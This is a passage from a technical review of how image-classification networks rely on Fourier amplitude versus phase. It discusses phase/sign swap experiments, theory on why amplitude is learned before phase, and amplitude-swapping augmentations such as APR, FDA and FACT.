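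These averages are also a problem for Yıldırım's conclusion that phase or sign decides the class in every architecture by the time of readout. They are averages of non-negative numbers, so their signs can't distinguish one image from another, and ResNet-50's final classifier must determine the class from their magnitudes. The signs before the last ReLU matter because they determine which values enter the averages.

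### Can the networks do without magnitude?

A more direct test keeps the phases or signs of each image's activations but replaces their magnitudes with averages over a batch of images. PRISM2D and GFNet stayed close to their normal 78% accuracy, and ViT-B/16 stayed above 90%. This is strong evidence that these three networks can classify images without image-specific activation magnitudes. The result resembles Oppenheim and Lim's finding that a picture remains recognisable with an average amplitude spectrum.

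ResNet-50's accuracy fell nearly to chance. Yıldırım takes this to mean that magnitude holds the signal after rectification, but the network was bound to fail this test. If every sign is positive, replacing the magnitudes with a common average gives every image in the batch identical activations, which no classifier could tell apart. A fairer test would average the magnitudes before the ReLU, where the signs still differ. Yıldırım reports no such result for ResNet-50.

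Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, count "on" and "off" as the two signs of a ReLU and reach the opposite result for a related network. They replaced every magnitude in every layer of a ResNet-18 with a random number while holding all the signs fixed, and the network still classified 93–95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When they instead reversed a random 20% of the signs, accuracy fell to about chance. The results disagree largely because Yıldırım counts the on/off pattern as magnitude, while Göring, Zhang and colleagues count it as sign.

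*SHADE* (2018) found an earlier hint of this. It replaced the ReLUs in one layer of each trained network with units that could only be on or off. After the layers above were trained further, the networks classified CIFAR-10 images as accurately as before.

Magnitudes still contribute, because those in one layer help determine the signs in the next. Göring and colleagues hid this contribution by restoring the correct signs at every layer, whereas their sign reversals could cause further errors in later layers. They acknowledge that the two tests are deliberately unequal. Magnitudes mattered more in their plain feedforward networks, which have no convolutions or skip connections. In such a network with ReLUs, random magnitudes lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points even though the signs were correct. With tanh, a nonlinear function that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically,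 accuracy fell by about 2 points.

Yıldırım also tried the reverse of the averaging test, keeping the magnitudes and randomising the phases, and accuracy fell to about 2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random phases at every layer could break a network just by giving it activations unlike any it normally produces. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cautions that breaking a network this way reveals little about how it works.

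Another control set all the magnitudes to one. The preprint's introduction reports that this also reduced accuracy to chance, but it describes the operation as destroying phase, and the results section gives no figure. If the introduction is right, the networks need the typical magnitude of each activation, even if they don't need the magnitudes of the individual image.

### The third-donor control

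The hybrid might change the prediction for reasons unrelated to B's identity. To check, Yıldırım kept A's magnitudes and replaced B's phases with those of an image C from a third class. The prediction should then move from B's class to C's.

PRISM2D carried class identity in phase at layers 2 and 9. At layer 2, the network named B's class in 72.2% of cases when B supplied the phases. When C supplied them, it named C's class in 76.4% of cases and B's in 1.4%. At layer 9, it named B's class in 75.9% of cases with B's phases. With C's phases, it named C's class in 84.3% of cases and B's in 2.7%.

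In the last layer of GFNet, the network predicted C's class in 74.5% of cases but still predicted B's class in 12.0%. The 12.0% is hard to explain because the new hybrid contains nothing from B, so we would expect a figure near 1%. The 84.3% for PRISM2D is also odd, since it exceeds the network's accuracy on intact images. The images chosen as C may have been unusually easy or related to B's class, or there may be an error in the procedure. The preprint doesn't discuss either number or give the number of images used in this control. The main effect is too large for these anomalies to overturn, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment.

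### How much of this is geometry?

The magnitudes of different images correlate more strongly in deeper layers, but the correlation stays near 0.6, well short of 1. Yıldırım uses this to argue that the hybrid is not simply B, as it would be if A's late-layer magnitudes were nearly the same as B's.

Yıldırım also measured the cosine between the hybrid and the phase donor, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction, and found values of 0.7 to 0.8. As the preprint's appendix explains, this isn't an independent check. Multiplying B's activations by their own signs makes them all positive, so for real numbers

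$$\cos(\tilde h_A,h_B)=\frac{\sum_i|h_{A,i}|\,|h_{B,i}|}{\lVert h_A\rVert\,\lVert h_B\rVert}=\cos(|h_A|,|h_B|).$$

The same identity holds for the other two versions of phase. Magnitudes are never negative, so the cosine is high for almost any pair of inputs.

The swap favours the sign donor even before training, as a calculation with random numbers shows. Let A and B be long lists of independent random numbers from the same bell curve, centred on zero. A hybrid with A's magnitudes and B's signs has a cosine of about 2/π, or 0.64, with B. Its cosine with A is about zero, because about half of its signs differ from A's. For complex numbers, the cosine with the phase donor is about π/4, or 0.79.

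This matters most near the end of a network, where the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class. These sums depend heavily on the activation vector's direction, much of which is preserved by the signs. Similarly, *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (2017) found that reducing weights to their signs largely preserved their dot products with the activations. Yıldırım makes the related point that a linear classifier already rewards a code based on angle. A high sign-following rate in the last layer may therefore show little more than that the activations there fall on both sides of zero.

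Geometry explains less about the early layers because many nonlinear steps follow them. A swapped photograph also has a high cosine with its phase donor, because photographs have similar amplitude spectra, yet PRISM2D and GFNet followed the phase donor only about 14% of the time. This makes PRISM2D's 72.2% at layer 2 and ViT-B/16's early response to sign more interesting than the headline figures.

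Even there, the hybrids are states the network would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives synthetic examples in which such states activate pathways the network doesn't normally use and still produce the result the experimenter expected. Researchers haven't settled how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over one such effect, in which an intervention succeeds through a normally dormant pathway. This problem is less likely to affect the averaging test than the swaps, because average magnitudes are at least typical, and a network is unlikely to keep nearly all its accuracy by accident.

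### Why a sign code doesn't show reliance on image phase

A classifier could measure the energy of a picture's vertical stripes and subtract 5 to get an activation. If a picket fence has an energy of 9 and gravel has an energy of 3, their activations are +4 and −2. The classifier labels a picture "fence" if the activation is positive and "gravel" if it is negative. It uses only the amplitude spectrum, so scrambling the picture's phases would never change the label.

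Under Yıldırım's swap, combining the fence's magnitude with the gravel's sign gives −4, so this classifier answers "gravel". The opposite swap gives +2, or "fence". The answer always matches the sign donor. The classifier also passes the averaging test, because replacing both magnitudes with 3 leaves both answers correct. By these measures it has a perfect sign code, although it relies entirely on input amplitude.

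Real CNNs may also discard one kind of phase while building up a sign code. In *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, Guth, Zarka and Mallat attribute class separation in CNNs to a mechanism that eliminates the phase of the filters' responses to the image. That phase is closer to Fourier phase than the sign of a deep activation is.

Comparing the measurements also suggests that internal and input phase are different things. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 score almost the same in their last layers, whereas in Kim and colleagues' swaps of whole photographs, a ViT-B followed phase far more often than a ResNet50. The tasks and training differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

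Yıldırım nevertheless suggests that the internal results explain why CNNs seem to favour texture and transformers shape, because magnitude corresponds to texture and phase to shape. Yıldırım calls this correspondence only a loose analogy when signs stand in for phase, as they do in the ViT-B/16 and late ResNet-50 results. The preprint includes no test with conflicting shapes and textures, and Burgert and colleagues dispute that CNNs have an inherent texture bias.

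The work is also a single-author preprint, and each of the two small networks comes from one training run. These two learned from about 127,000 images and the other two from the full ImageNet, so differences between the networks may reflect their training data rather than their architecture. As Yıldırım acknowledges, the difference in training data matters less for trends across the layers of a single network. The results agree across the four networks, but they rely on three different definitions of phase, so the 76% for PRISM2D and the 91% for ViT-B/16 don't measure the same thing.

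A further experiment could give a network swapped photographs, record the signs in its late layers, and compare them with the signs that each intact donor produces. A close match with the phase donor would show that the sign code depends on input phase, while a close match with the amplitude donor would support Chen and colleagues. Networks often name neither donor's class, so the signs may well match neither donor.

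## Why do networks learn amplitude information before phase information?

Starting from random weights, a network finds differences in amplitude much more easily than differences in phase. This is because phases affect only the higher-order statistics of translation-invariant data, and a nearly random network hardly responds to those statistics. Ricci and colleagues demonstrated this order of learning in May 2026 and calculated, for a simplified case, how much longer phase should take. Their results show which information networks learn first, but not that a fully trained network relies on amplitude.

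### Cotton and lace

Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell cotton from lace in greyscale photographs from the ALOT texture collection. The network received each patch of 16 × 16 pixels as a list of 256 numbers. It had one hidden layer of 30 units and a single output, with a target of 1 for cotton and −1 for lace. Textures suit the question because they look much the same everywhere, which makes them nearly translation-invariant.

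During training, they tested the network on new patches and on swapped versions of them, in which each patch kept its own amplitudes but took its phases from a patch of the other class. The correct answer for a swapped patch was the class its amplitudes came from. A network that used only amplitude would therefore do equally well on both sets, and one that used phase would do worse on the swapped set.

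After an initial period without progress, the network improved about equally on both sets. Its performance on the swapped patches fell behind only later, so it had used amplitude first and phase afterwards. The curves are averages over eight random starts.

If the network falls behind on swapped patches, phase has begun to affect its output, but this doesn't show that the network now assigns those patches to the phase donor's class. With these targets, an output of 0 has a squared error of 1 for either class, while a network that fully followed the phase donor would have an error of 4. The amplitude information that the network learned first may also have been partly average brightness, which is the amplitude of the zero-frequency wave. The paper's appendix describes removing the average image of each class for a later experiment on photographs, but not for the textures.

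### A task that only phase can solve

To measure how hard phase is to learn by itself, Ricci and colleagues designed two classes of synthetic signals with the same mean and covariance. Each signal has N values. One class is Gaussian noise with a translation-invariant covariance, so its phases are independent and uniform. To make the other class, they take the same kind of noise and change the phase φ of a single wave, at frequency k₀, to

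$$\psi=\varphi+\varepsilon\sin\varphi+U.$$

Here ε sets the strength of the change, and U is 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, chosen at random. Every amplitude stays the same.

The sine term makes some phases more common than others, and with the random quarter-turns, the altered phases cluster around four angles. Detecting this takes fourth-order statistics, because raising a coefficient to a power multiplies its phase by that power. In the square, the quarter-turns become half-turns, which cancel on average, and they also cancel in the cube. In the fourth power, they become full turns, which change nothing. The average of e^{4iψ} is therefore zero for noise but about 0.38 for the altered wave when ε is 1.2, the value in the simulations.

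Ricci and colleagues call data translation-invariant whenever its covariance doesn't depend on position, even if other statistics do, so the model can put its signal in the phase of a single wave. This is much simpler phase information than an edge, which needs many waves to line up. If edges can appear anywhere in the frame, each wave's phase is uniformly distributed on its own, and only the relations between phases are informative. Relations among three waves can already show up in third-order statistics, so phase information in real images may be easier to find than the model's synthetic signal.

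### Why phase needs so many examples

The theory concerns a single neuron with output σ(w·x), where x is the signal, w is a list of N weights with total length 1, and σ is a smooth function that treats positive and negative inputs alike. Training minimises the average of

$$1-y\,\sigma(w\cdot x),$$

with y = 1 for the altered signals and y = −1 for noise. The method is online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a new example at every step, adjusts the weights slightly and never uses that example again.

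The classes differ only along two directions, u and v, which are the cosine and sine waves at frequency k₀. To solve the task, w has to turn towards them. Its progress is measured by the overlaps α_u = w·u and α_v = w·v, which are typically about 1/√N at the start. If the spectrum is flat, so that all waves are equally strong on average, the average loss is

$$L=1-c_1(\alpha_u^4+\alpha_v^4)+c_2\,\alpha_u^2\alpha_v^2+\dots$$

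The information exponent is the lowest power of the overlaps in this expansion, which here is 4. If the classes differed in the wave's average energy instead, the expansion would contain squared overlaps and the exponent would be 2. The pull towards the right direction is the slope of the loss, which is proportional to the overlap α for an exponent of 2 and to α³ for an exponent of 4. For N = 256, the starting overlap is about 1/16, so the pull from amplitude is initially about 256 times as strong as the pull from phase, ignoring constants.

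Ricci and colleagues prove that, with far fewer than N³ examples, both overlaps tend to zero as N grows. With far more than N³ log² N examples and a suitable step size, both overlaps exceed some fixed positive value with a probability that approaches 1. They call this "weak recovery" because the neuron has aligned with the right directions, but not necessarily fully.

A rough calculation shows where the cube comes from. With step size δ, the pull adds about δα³ to the overlap at each step, so the overlap takes about N/δ steps to grow from its starting value of 1/√N. Each example also pushes the overlap by about δ in a random direction, and over those steps the pushes add up to about √(δN). This total exceeds the starting overlap unless δ is at most about 1/N², and at that step size growth takes about N³ steps. With an exponent of 2, the same reasoning gives roughly N log N steps.

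For a 16 × 16 patch, N³ is about 17 million, while N log N is about 1,400. For a grey photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, N³ is about 10¹⁴, while ImageNet has only 1.3 million training images. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the theorem doesn't fix the constants. In a simulation with N = 100, the neuron found the altered wave at around N³ steps, but not after about N or N² steps.

The theorem applies to one neuron and one training method, and other methods may need fewer examples. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) analysed a related task whose signal also starts at fourth order. In principle, that signal can be detected with a number of examples proportional to the dimension d. Algorithms that finish in a reasonable time probably need about d², although this depends on an unproven conjecture. In experiments, neural networks learned the task at the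 predicted sample sizes, while models with a fixed random first layer needed far more data.

### How a 1/f spectrum can help

Ricci and colleagues saw no large gap between the cotton and lace network's first improvement and its first use of phase, although the theorem suggests a long delay. They attribute the difference to the theorem's assumption of a flat spectrum, since real images have a 1/f spectrum.

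Let λ be the variance of the data along the altered wave, with λ = 1 for a flat spectrum. Ricci and colleagues prove that the leading phase term increases from about α⁴ for a flat spectrum to about λ²α⁴ for a stronger wave. At the start of training, α⁴ is about 1/N², so if λ is about √N, the term is about 1/N, the size of a squared overlap. In this sense, the stronger wave lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. For N = 256, a wave with 16 times the usual variance makes the initial phase signal 256 times as large.

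The spectrum can help in this way even when both classes have the same spectrum. The neuron's weights first align with the strong waves in general, which narrows the search for the informative wave from all N directions to a few candidates.

Ricci and colleagues conjecture the resulting learning speed but do not prove it. They conjecture that a number of examples proportional to N is not enough for weak recovery if no wave's variance grows with N. They also conjecture that N examples, times logarithmic factors, are enough if the altered wave has a variance of about √N and the other strong waves have variances between √N and N. They calculated the average drift of the overlaps but not the random fluctuations around it, which a proof would require. They also replaced the smooth power law with a handful of strong waves and gave all the others a variance of 1.

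In a simulation with N = 300 and six strong waves, the neuron found the strong waves by about 100,000 steps, but the loss began to fall only after about a million steps, as the neuron settled on the informative wave and dropped the other five. Learning was still much faster than with a flat spectrum, where even N³ steps (27 million) may not be enough for weak recovery. A single value of N can't confirm the conjectured scaling, since 100,000 is about 60 times N log N but also about N².

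The λ² factor should also slow the learning of some phases. If the informative wave has a tenth of the usual variance, the phase term shrinks a hundredfold. A 1/f spectrum should therefore speed up learning from the phases of coarse waves and delay learning from the phases of fine waves, which noise also changes most easily. The conjecture covers only the case where the informative wave is strong.

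### Training with flattened or shared amplitudes

Ricci and colleagues tested the role of the spectrum by training the same kind of small network on three versions of the cotton and lace patches, at sizes from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32. The first version was unaltered, the second had every amplitude set to one, and in the third, each lace patch had the amplitudes of a cotton patch, so both classes had the same natural spectrum.

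In both altered versions, only phase could separate the classes, but the networks started learning considerably later with flattened amplitudes than with shared ones. If the spectrum mattered only as a clue to the class, the two versions should have been about equally hard.

A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on ten broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, boat and fungus. Flattening the amplitudes delayed learning, and sharing a natural spectrum sped it up again. Ricci and colleagues removed the average image of each class and gave all three versions the same overall mean and standard deviation, so a difference in contrast can't explain the result. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 with plain SGD and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They present the results as loss curves and don't quantify the speed-up. It is also unclear how they shared the ImageNet amplitudes,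 because the main text describes using average amplitudes but the appendix refers to the procedure for textures.

Flattening the spectrum removes differences in strength between waves, but it also puts most of the energy in fine detail. In a square image, about three quarters of the waves have a horizontal or vertical frequency in the top half of the range, so a flat spectrum puts about three quarters of the energy there. If the most useful phases belong to coarse waves, flattening makes them harder to detect among the fine detail. This agrees with the theory, which requires the informative wave itself to be strong, but it means that a steep spectrum may help only if it favours the informative waves. Training on images whose *fine* waves are the strongest would test this.

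The ResNet-18 runs show that a natural spectrum makes phase easier to learn, but not that the ResNet-18 used amplitude first. Ricci and colleagues report the swap test during training only for the small network on textures.

### Other evidence that simple statistics come first

Earlier experiments on photographs found a similar order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution for each class. The Gaussian images had the right mean and covariance for their class but no higher-order structure. For about the first 50 training steps, both networks were equally accurate on real CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on two sets of more realistic images, made by image generators, matched the CIFAR-10-trained network for about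 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Refinetti and colleagues call this tendency the "distributional simplicity bias". They found it in several CNNs, a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, so random starting weights can't be the whole explanation. But a Gaussian model can explain only a very short stage of training. At 128 images per step, the 50 steps in that stage cover 6,400 images, while the full training run made 200 passes through a set of 50,000.

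Means and covariances also differ from amplitude spectra. The mean of many ship images may show a dark shape in the middle of a blue background, and the position of that shape depends on phase. Photographs of objects are only roughly translation-invariant, so their covariances also contain some information about position. Early reliance on these statistics is therefore only indirect evidence of early reliance on amplitude.

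An experiment in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, by Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), comes closer to an amplitude swap. They edited images of one class so that the class's mean and covariance matched those of another class, while moving the pixel values as little as possible on average. The edit is

$$T(x)=A(x-m_P)+m_Q,$$

where m_P and m_Q are the mean images of the original and target classes, and the matrix A changes one covariance into the other. If both covariances were translation-invariant, A would simply multiply the amplitude of each wave by

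$$\sqrt{S_Q/S_P},$$

where S_P and S_Q are the wave's average energies in the two classes. Apart from the shift in the mean, the edit would then give each image the target class's typical amplitudes and leave its phases alone.

Belrose and colleagues trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the edited ones. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, ConvNeXt networks (a modern type of CNN) assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class, compared with 10% for random guessing. A network that recognised the original objects would have scored well below 10%. This is good evidence that networks trained on real photographs go through a stage in which low-order statistics can override the rest of the image.

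The bias isn't specific to images. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers trained on text stop improving on interactions among a few words while they are still learning interactions among many. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

*Position* (2026) suggests that networks may simply learn common patterns first, and that common patterns in nature tend to be simple. This may help explain the learning order on photographs, but it doesn't easily explain results on synthetic data. In *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), a two-layer network had to distinguish noise from data with one signal in the mean, one in the covariance and one in the higher-order statistics. The higher-order signal had the highest signal-to-noise setting (10, compared with 5 for the covariance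 and 1 for the mean), although settings for different orders aren't directly comparable. The network still learned the mean signal first, then the covariance signal, then the higher-order signal, with long plateaus in between.

*Position* also distinguishes this bias from "spectral bias", the tendency of networks to learn functions that vary slowly before ones that vary quickly. The frequencies in spectral bias describe how the network's output changes with its input, not the waves that make up a picture, so spectral bias by itself does not predict that a network will learn amplitude before phase.

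### Do networks move on from amplitude?

Belrose and colleagues found that the early sensitivity to low-order statistics fades. By the end of training, networks were much less likely to assign the altered images to the class whose statistics the images had, and often did so at rates below chance. Network size made little difference. The decline was small for simple datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances alone are enough to make recognisable digits.

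A network may also never learn more complex information if simple information is sufficient. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the class perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect.

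Both results make sense if a network learns new information only while it is still making errors. If amplitude separated two classes perfectly, a network could learn amplitude first and never learn phase. This is unlikely for everyday photographs, because Tan and colleagues' network was far less accurate after learning from amplitude labels than from phase labels. The cotton and lace network began using phase without any special training method, which is some evidence against Chen and colleagues' assumption that a network will favour amplitude unless its training restricts it. However, their assumption was about CNNs, and the cotton and lace network was a small fully connected network.

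Studies of texture and shape give a less complete picture of a similar shift. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images to test a CNN during ImageNet training. The share of images it classified by texture peaked very early and then declined. At its most accurate point, the network still classified 50% of the images by texture and only 15% by shape.

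Hermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images with strong colour changes, blur and noise, and tripled its training time from 90 to 270 passes through ImageNet. Its shape matches rose from 33.3% to 38.3% and its texture matches fell from 27.1% to 23.3%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell slightly. Longer training can therefore shift a network towards shape, at least with that kind of training data. However, texture in the test images includes much more than amplitude, so we can't infer from this result how the network would classify swapped images.

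There is less evidence about the effect of more data. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single neuron on synthetic data sets of different sizes. With few examples, the neuron did no better on the original data than on Gaussian imitations with the same means and covariances, so higher-order structure helped only once there were enough examples. Larger training sets also helped the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested on distorted photographs. But the scores are averages over 17 kinds of test image, so they don't show whether more data made the networks rely less on amplitude.

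## How do augmentations recombine amplitude and phase?

An augmentation alters training images in ways that shouldn't change their labels, so that a network learns not to depend on the altered features. The augmentations that recombine spectra give each image new amplitudes and keep its phases. The most drastic version takes all the amplitudes from a randomly chosen second image. Milder versions replace only the amplitudes of the coarsest waves, or blend the amplitudes of two images. All of them rely on the assumption that amplitude has little to do with what an image shows, which is truer for some tasks than others.

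### Swapping amplitudes within a batch

Networks train on small batches of images. In APR-P, Chen and colleagues' method for pairs of images, each batch goes through these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that every image x gets a random partner x′.
3. Fourier-transform both images, one colour channel at a time, and separate the amplitudes from the phases.
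4. Join the amplitudes of x′ to the phases of x.
5. Apply the inverse transform.
6. Clip any pixel values that fall outside the permitted range.
7. Train the network on the result, using the label of x, the phase donor.

With A for amplitude, φ for phase and 𝓕⁻¹ for the inverse transform, this is

$$\text{APR-P}(x,x')=\mathcal F^{-1}\left[A_{x'}\,e^{i\varphi_{x}}\right].$$

Some text copies of Chen and colleagues' preprint give both spectra the same index, which would return the original image. The conference version gives the correct formula, and the surrounding text makes the swap clear either way.

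The paper doesn't specify how to treat colour channels or pixel values outside the valid range. Related methods transform each channel separately, and clipping is the simplest way to handle those values. The shuffle pairs about one image per batch with itself, whatever the batch size, which leaves that image unchanged.

### Two views of one image

APR-S needs only one image. It makes two altered copies, S(x) and S̃(x), for example by rotating or cropping, and joins the amplitudes of one to the phases of the other:

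$$\text{APR-S}(x)=\mathcal F^{-1}\left[A_{\tilde S(x)}\,e^{i\varphi_{S(x)}}\right].$$

Chen and colleagues borrow the alterations from AugMix, an earlier augmentation method. They leave out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these may overlap with the corruptions in the benchmarks.

APR-S changes the amplitudes less than APR-P does. Rotating an image rotates its amplitude spectrum by the same angle, and shifting the image hardly affects the amplitudes. The new amplitudes therefore belong to the same object, and the result looks more like the original than it does with APR-P.

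The two methods also protect against different disturbances. Chen and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded a network's errors. APR-P made the network more tolerant of all frequencies, especially low and intermediate ones. APR-S helped with high frequencies but left the network sensitive to intermediate ones.

APR-SP uses both methods. Chen and colleagues give no formula for it, but if every image goes through APR-S and then APR-P, the result (ignoring clipping) is

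$$\text{APR-SP}(x,x')=\mathcal F^{-1}\left[A_{\tilde S(x')}\,e^{i\varphi_{S(x)}}\right].$$

The second swap discards the amplitudes that x received in the first. The result is APR-P applied to altered images, so the network trains on true APR-S images only if some images skip the second swap.

### Why swapping should discourage the use of amplitude

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that amplitude indicates the right class in 90% of intact photographs. Consider a network that uses only amplitude and gives the indicated class a probability of 90%. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so this network's loss averages 0.33 on intact photographs. In APR-P images, the amplitudes come from a random partner and indicate the right class only half the time, which raises the average loss to 1.20. Giving each class a probability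 of 50% would lower it to 0.69. Training on these images therefore pushes the network to ignore amplitude and use phase to identify the class.

The push away from amplitude is weaker if training also includes the original images. If half the images are intact, amplitude indicates the right class 70% of the time overall. A network with no other information about the class then minimises its loss, at 0.61, by lowering the probability it gives to the class amplitude indicates to 70%. It could reduce the loss to 0.51 by learning to recognise swapped images from their hazy look, ignoring amplitude in those and using a probability of 90% in clean ones. In that case the augmentation would hardly change how the network treats clean photographs. A network that can identify the class reliably from phase would gain little from either strategy.

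None of this applies to APR-S, where the amplitudes still come from an image of the right class. If APR-S makes a network rely less on amplitude, it must do so by making the amplitudes more variable or less well matched to the phases.

A more formal argument comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*. They consider a classifier that computes a weighted sum of features h for each class, and approximate its average loss over augmented images g(x) as

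$$\ell(W^{\top}\bar h,\,y)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\right],\qquad \Delta=W^{\top}\left(\bar h-h(g(x))\right).$$

Here ℓ is the loss, y the label, W the weights, h̄ the features averaged over all augmented versions, and H the curvature of the loss. The second term is never negative and grows when the classifier puts large weights on features that vary under augmentation, so minimising the loss should shrink those weights.

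Xu and colleagues then assume that each feature derives either from amplitude, and varies a lot, or from phase, and hardly varies. Much of their conclusion depends on this assumption. But changing the amplitudes also changes the sharpness and contrast of every edge, so most features in a real CNN will respond to both spectra. The mathematics supports the more modest claim that the classifier will favour whichever features the augmentation changes least.

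### Swapping only the coarse waves

Before APR, researchers had already used amplitude swaps to deal with domain shift, a change in the source or look of the images between training and use. In *FDA*, Yang and Soatto (2020) wanted to train a network on street scenes from a video game and use it on photographs of real streets. The task was semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The game images were useful because they came with labels, and labelling pixels by hand is slow.

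Their method, Fourier Domain Adaptation (FDA), gives each game image the low-frequency amplitudes of a random real photograph. Write s for the game image and t for the photograph. The new amplitudes are

$$\hat A=M_\beta A_t+(1-M_\beta)A_s,$$

where M_β is 1 for waves whose vertical and horizontal frequencies are at most β times the image's height and width, and 0 for the rest. The phases of s stay the same, so the road and the cars stay where their labels say they are. Larger windows make the game image look more like the photograph but add visible artefacts, so Yang and Soatto keep β at 0.15 or less.

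The networks were trained on 24,966 game images from the GTA5 dataset and tested on 500 photographs from CityScapes. The score, mIoU, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over 19 classes. A network trained with FDA and no additional loss scored 44.64%, compared with 42.7% for CyCADA, a more complicated method that trains a second network to translate the images. Averaging three networks and retraining them on their own confident predictions raised the score to 50.45%.

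Window size made little difference. With one additional loss term, the scores for β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 were 44.61%, 44.6% and 45.01%, even though the largest window covers 81 times as many waves as the smallest. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from matching the broadest features of the photographs, such as overall brightness and colour. But the comparison includes no network trained on unaltered game images, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

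### Blending two amplitude spectra

FDA needs images from the place where the network will be used. Xu and colleagues addressed domain generalisation, where no such images are available in advance. They train on several known domains and mix amplitudes among them:

$$\hat A=(1-\lambda)A_x+\lambda A_{x'},\qquad \lambda\sim U(0,\eta).$$

For each image, the strength λ is a random number between 0 and η. The phases and the label come from x. Because the phases stay the same and the inverse transform is linear, the result is a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of x and its full swap.

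An image keeps on average half of its own amplitudes with η = 1 and 90% with η = 0.2, the value Xu and colleagues use for one dataset. The amplitudes therefore still contain some information about the class, unlike in APR-P. Training also includes the original images, so the network could in principle treat clean and altered images differently.

Xu and colleagues discourage this by adding a consistency loss. The loss uses a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's weights. It penalises differences between the first network's class probabilities for the altered image and the teacher's for the original, and vice versa. If the first network relied on amplitude only in clean images, its predictions would tend to differ from the teacher's, which would increase the loss. They call the whole method FACT.

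### One image under three methods

The four-pixel signals from the first section show how the methods differ. Signal a = (3, 1, 0, 0) keeps its phases, and b = (0, 1, 0, 2) supplies amplitudes. The window covers overall brightness (wave 0) and the coarse wave, whose two mirrored halves are waves 1 and 3.

| Method | Amplitudes of waves 0 to 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3.16, 2, 3.16 | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
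| Full swap | 3, 1, 3, 1 | (1.97, 0.16, 1.03, −0.16) |
| Window swap | 3, 1, 2, 1 | (1.72, 0.41, 0.78, 0.09) |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 3.5, 2.08, 2.5, 2.08 | (2.49, 0.58, 0.51, −0.08) |

The peak stays at the first pixel every time. The full swap creates a false bump at the third pixel, about half as high as the peak. Relative to the peak, the bump is slightly lower after the window swap and only a fifth as high after interpolation.

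In a full-sized photograph, a window swap leaves most waves unchanged but replaces much of the contrast. In an idealised 256 × 256 image with a 1/f spectrum, a window with β = 0.09 contains about 3% of the waves but about two thirds of the energy, not counting overall brightness.

Xu and colleagues compared the three methods on PACS, which has 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains. They trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on three domains and tested it on the fourth. The figures are percent accuracy on each test domain.

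| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 77.6 | 76.8 | 95.9 | 69.5 | 79.9 |
| Window swap | 82.0 | 76.2 | 93.9 | 77.3 | 82.3 |
| Full swap | 83.5 | 76.1 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 82.8 |
| Interpolation | 83.9 | 77.0 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 83.4 |
| Consistency loss alone | 82.7 | 78.1 | 95.4 | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| Interpolation and consistency loss (FACT) | 85.4 | 78.4 | 95.2 | 79.2 | 84.5 |

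All three amplitude changes help a lot with art and sketches but hardly at all with cartoons. Xu and colleagues suggest that changing amplitudes only within a window lets the network overfit to the rest, and that a full swap may be too aggressive. But the differences between the three methods are small, and each figure averages only three runs. Interpolation's clearest advantage is on photographs, where the full swap lowers accuracy by over a percentage point.

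The consistency loss also provides more than half of FACT's improvement without any change to the amplitudes, so not all of that improvement is evidence for the value of phase.

### What if amplitude does indicate the class?

APR-P treats any link between amplitude and class as misleading. If the link still holds when the network is in use, the network loses a useful clue. Cotton and lace are an example, because Ricci and colleagues' network first learned to tell them apart by amplitude. Burgert and colleagues' satellite images, where texture mattered more, may be another.

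A network loses little by ignoring amplitude if phase provides the same information. Tan and colleagues showed that amplitude carries some class information in CIFAR-10. Yet Chen and colleagues found that APR-P lowered the average error of four networks on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 5.0%. On ImageNet, the error rose from 23.9% to 24.4%.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, photographs also benefited least from FACT, which lowered accuracy on them by 0.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may not use helpful low-level clues when it relies mainly on phase.

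They also trained networks from scratch on phase-only images, with every amplitude set to a constant, and on amplitude-only images, with every phase set to a constant. For each combination of training and test domain, they compared accuracy with that of a network trained on original images. Phase-only training raised accuracy in 11 of 16 combinations, with the largest gain (21 percentage points) when the network trained on sketches and was tested on cartoons. It lowered accuracy when networks trained on art or cartoons were tested on photographs.

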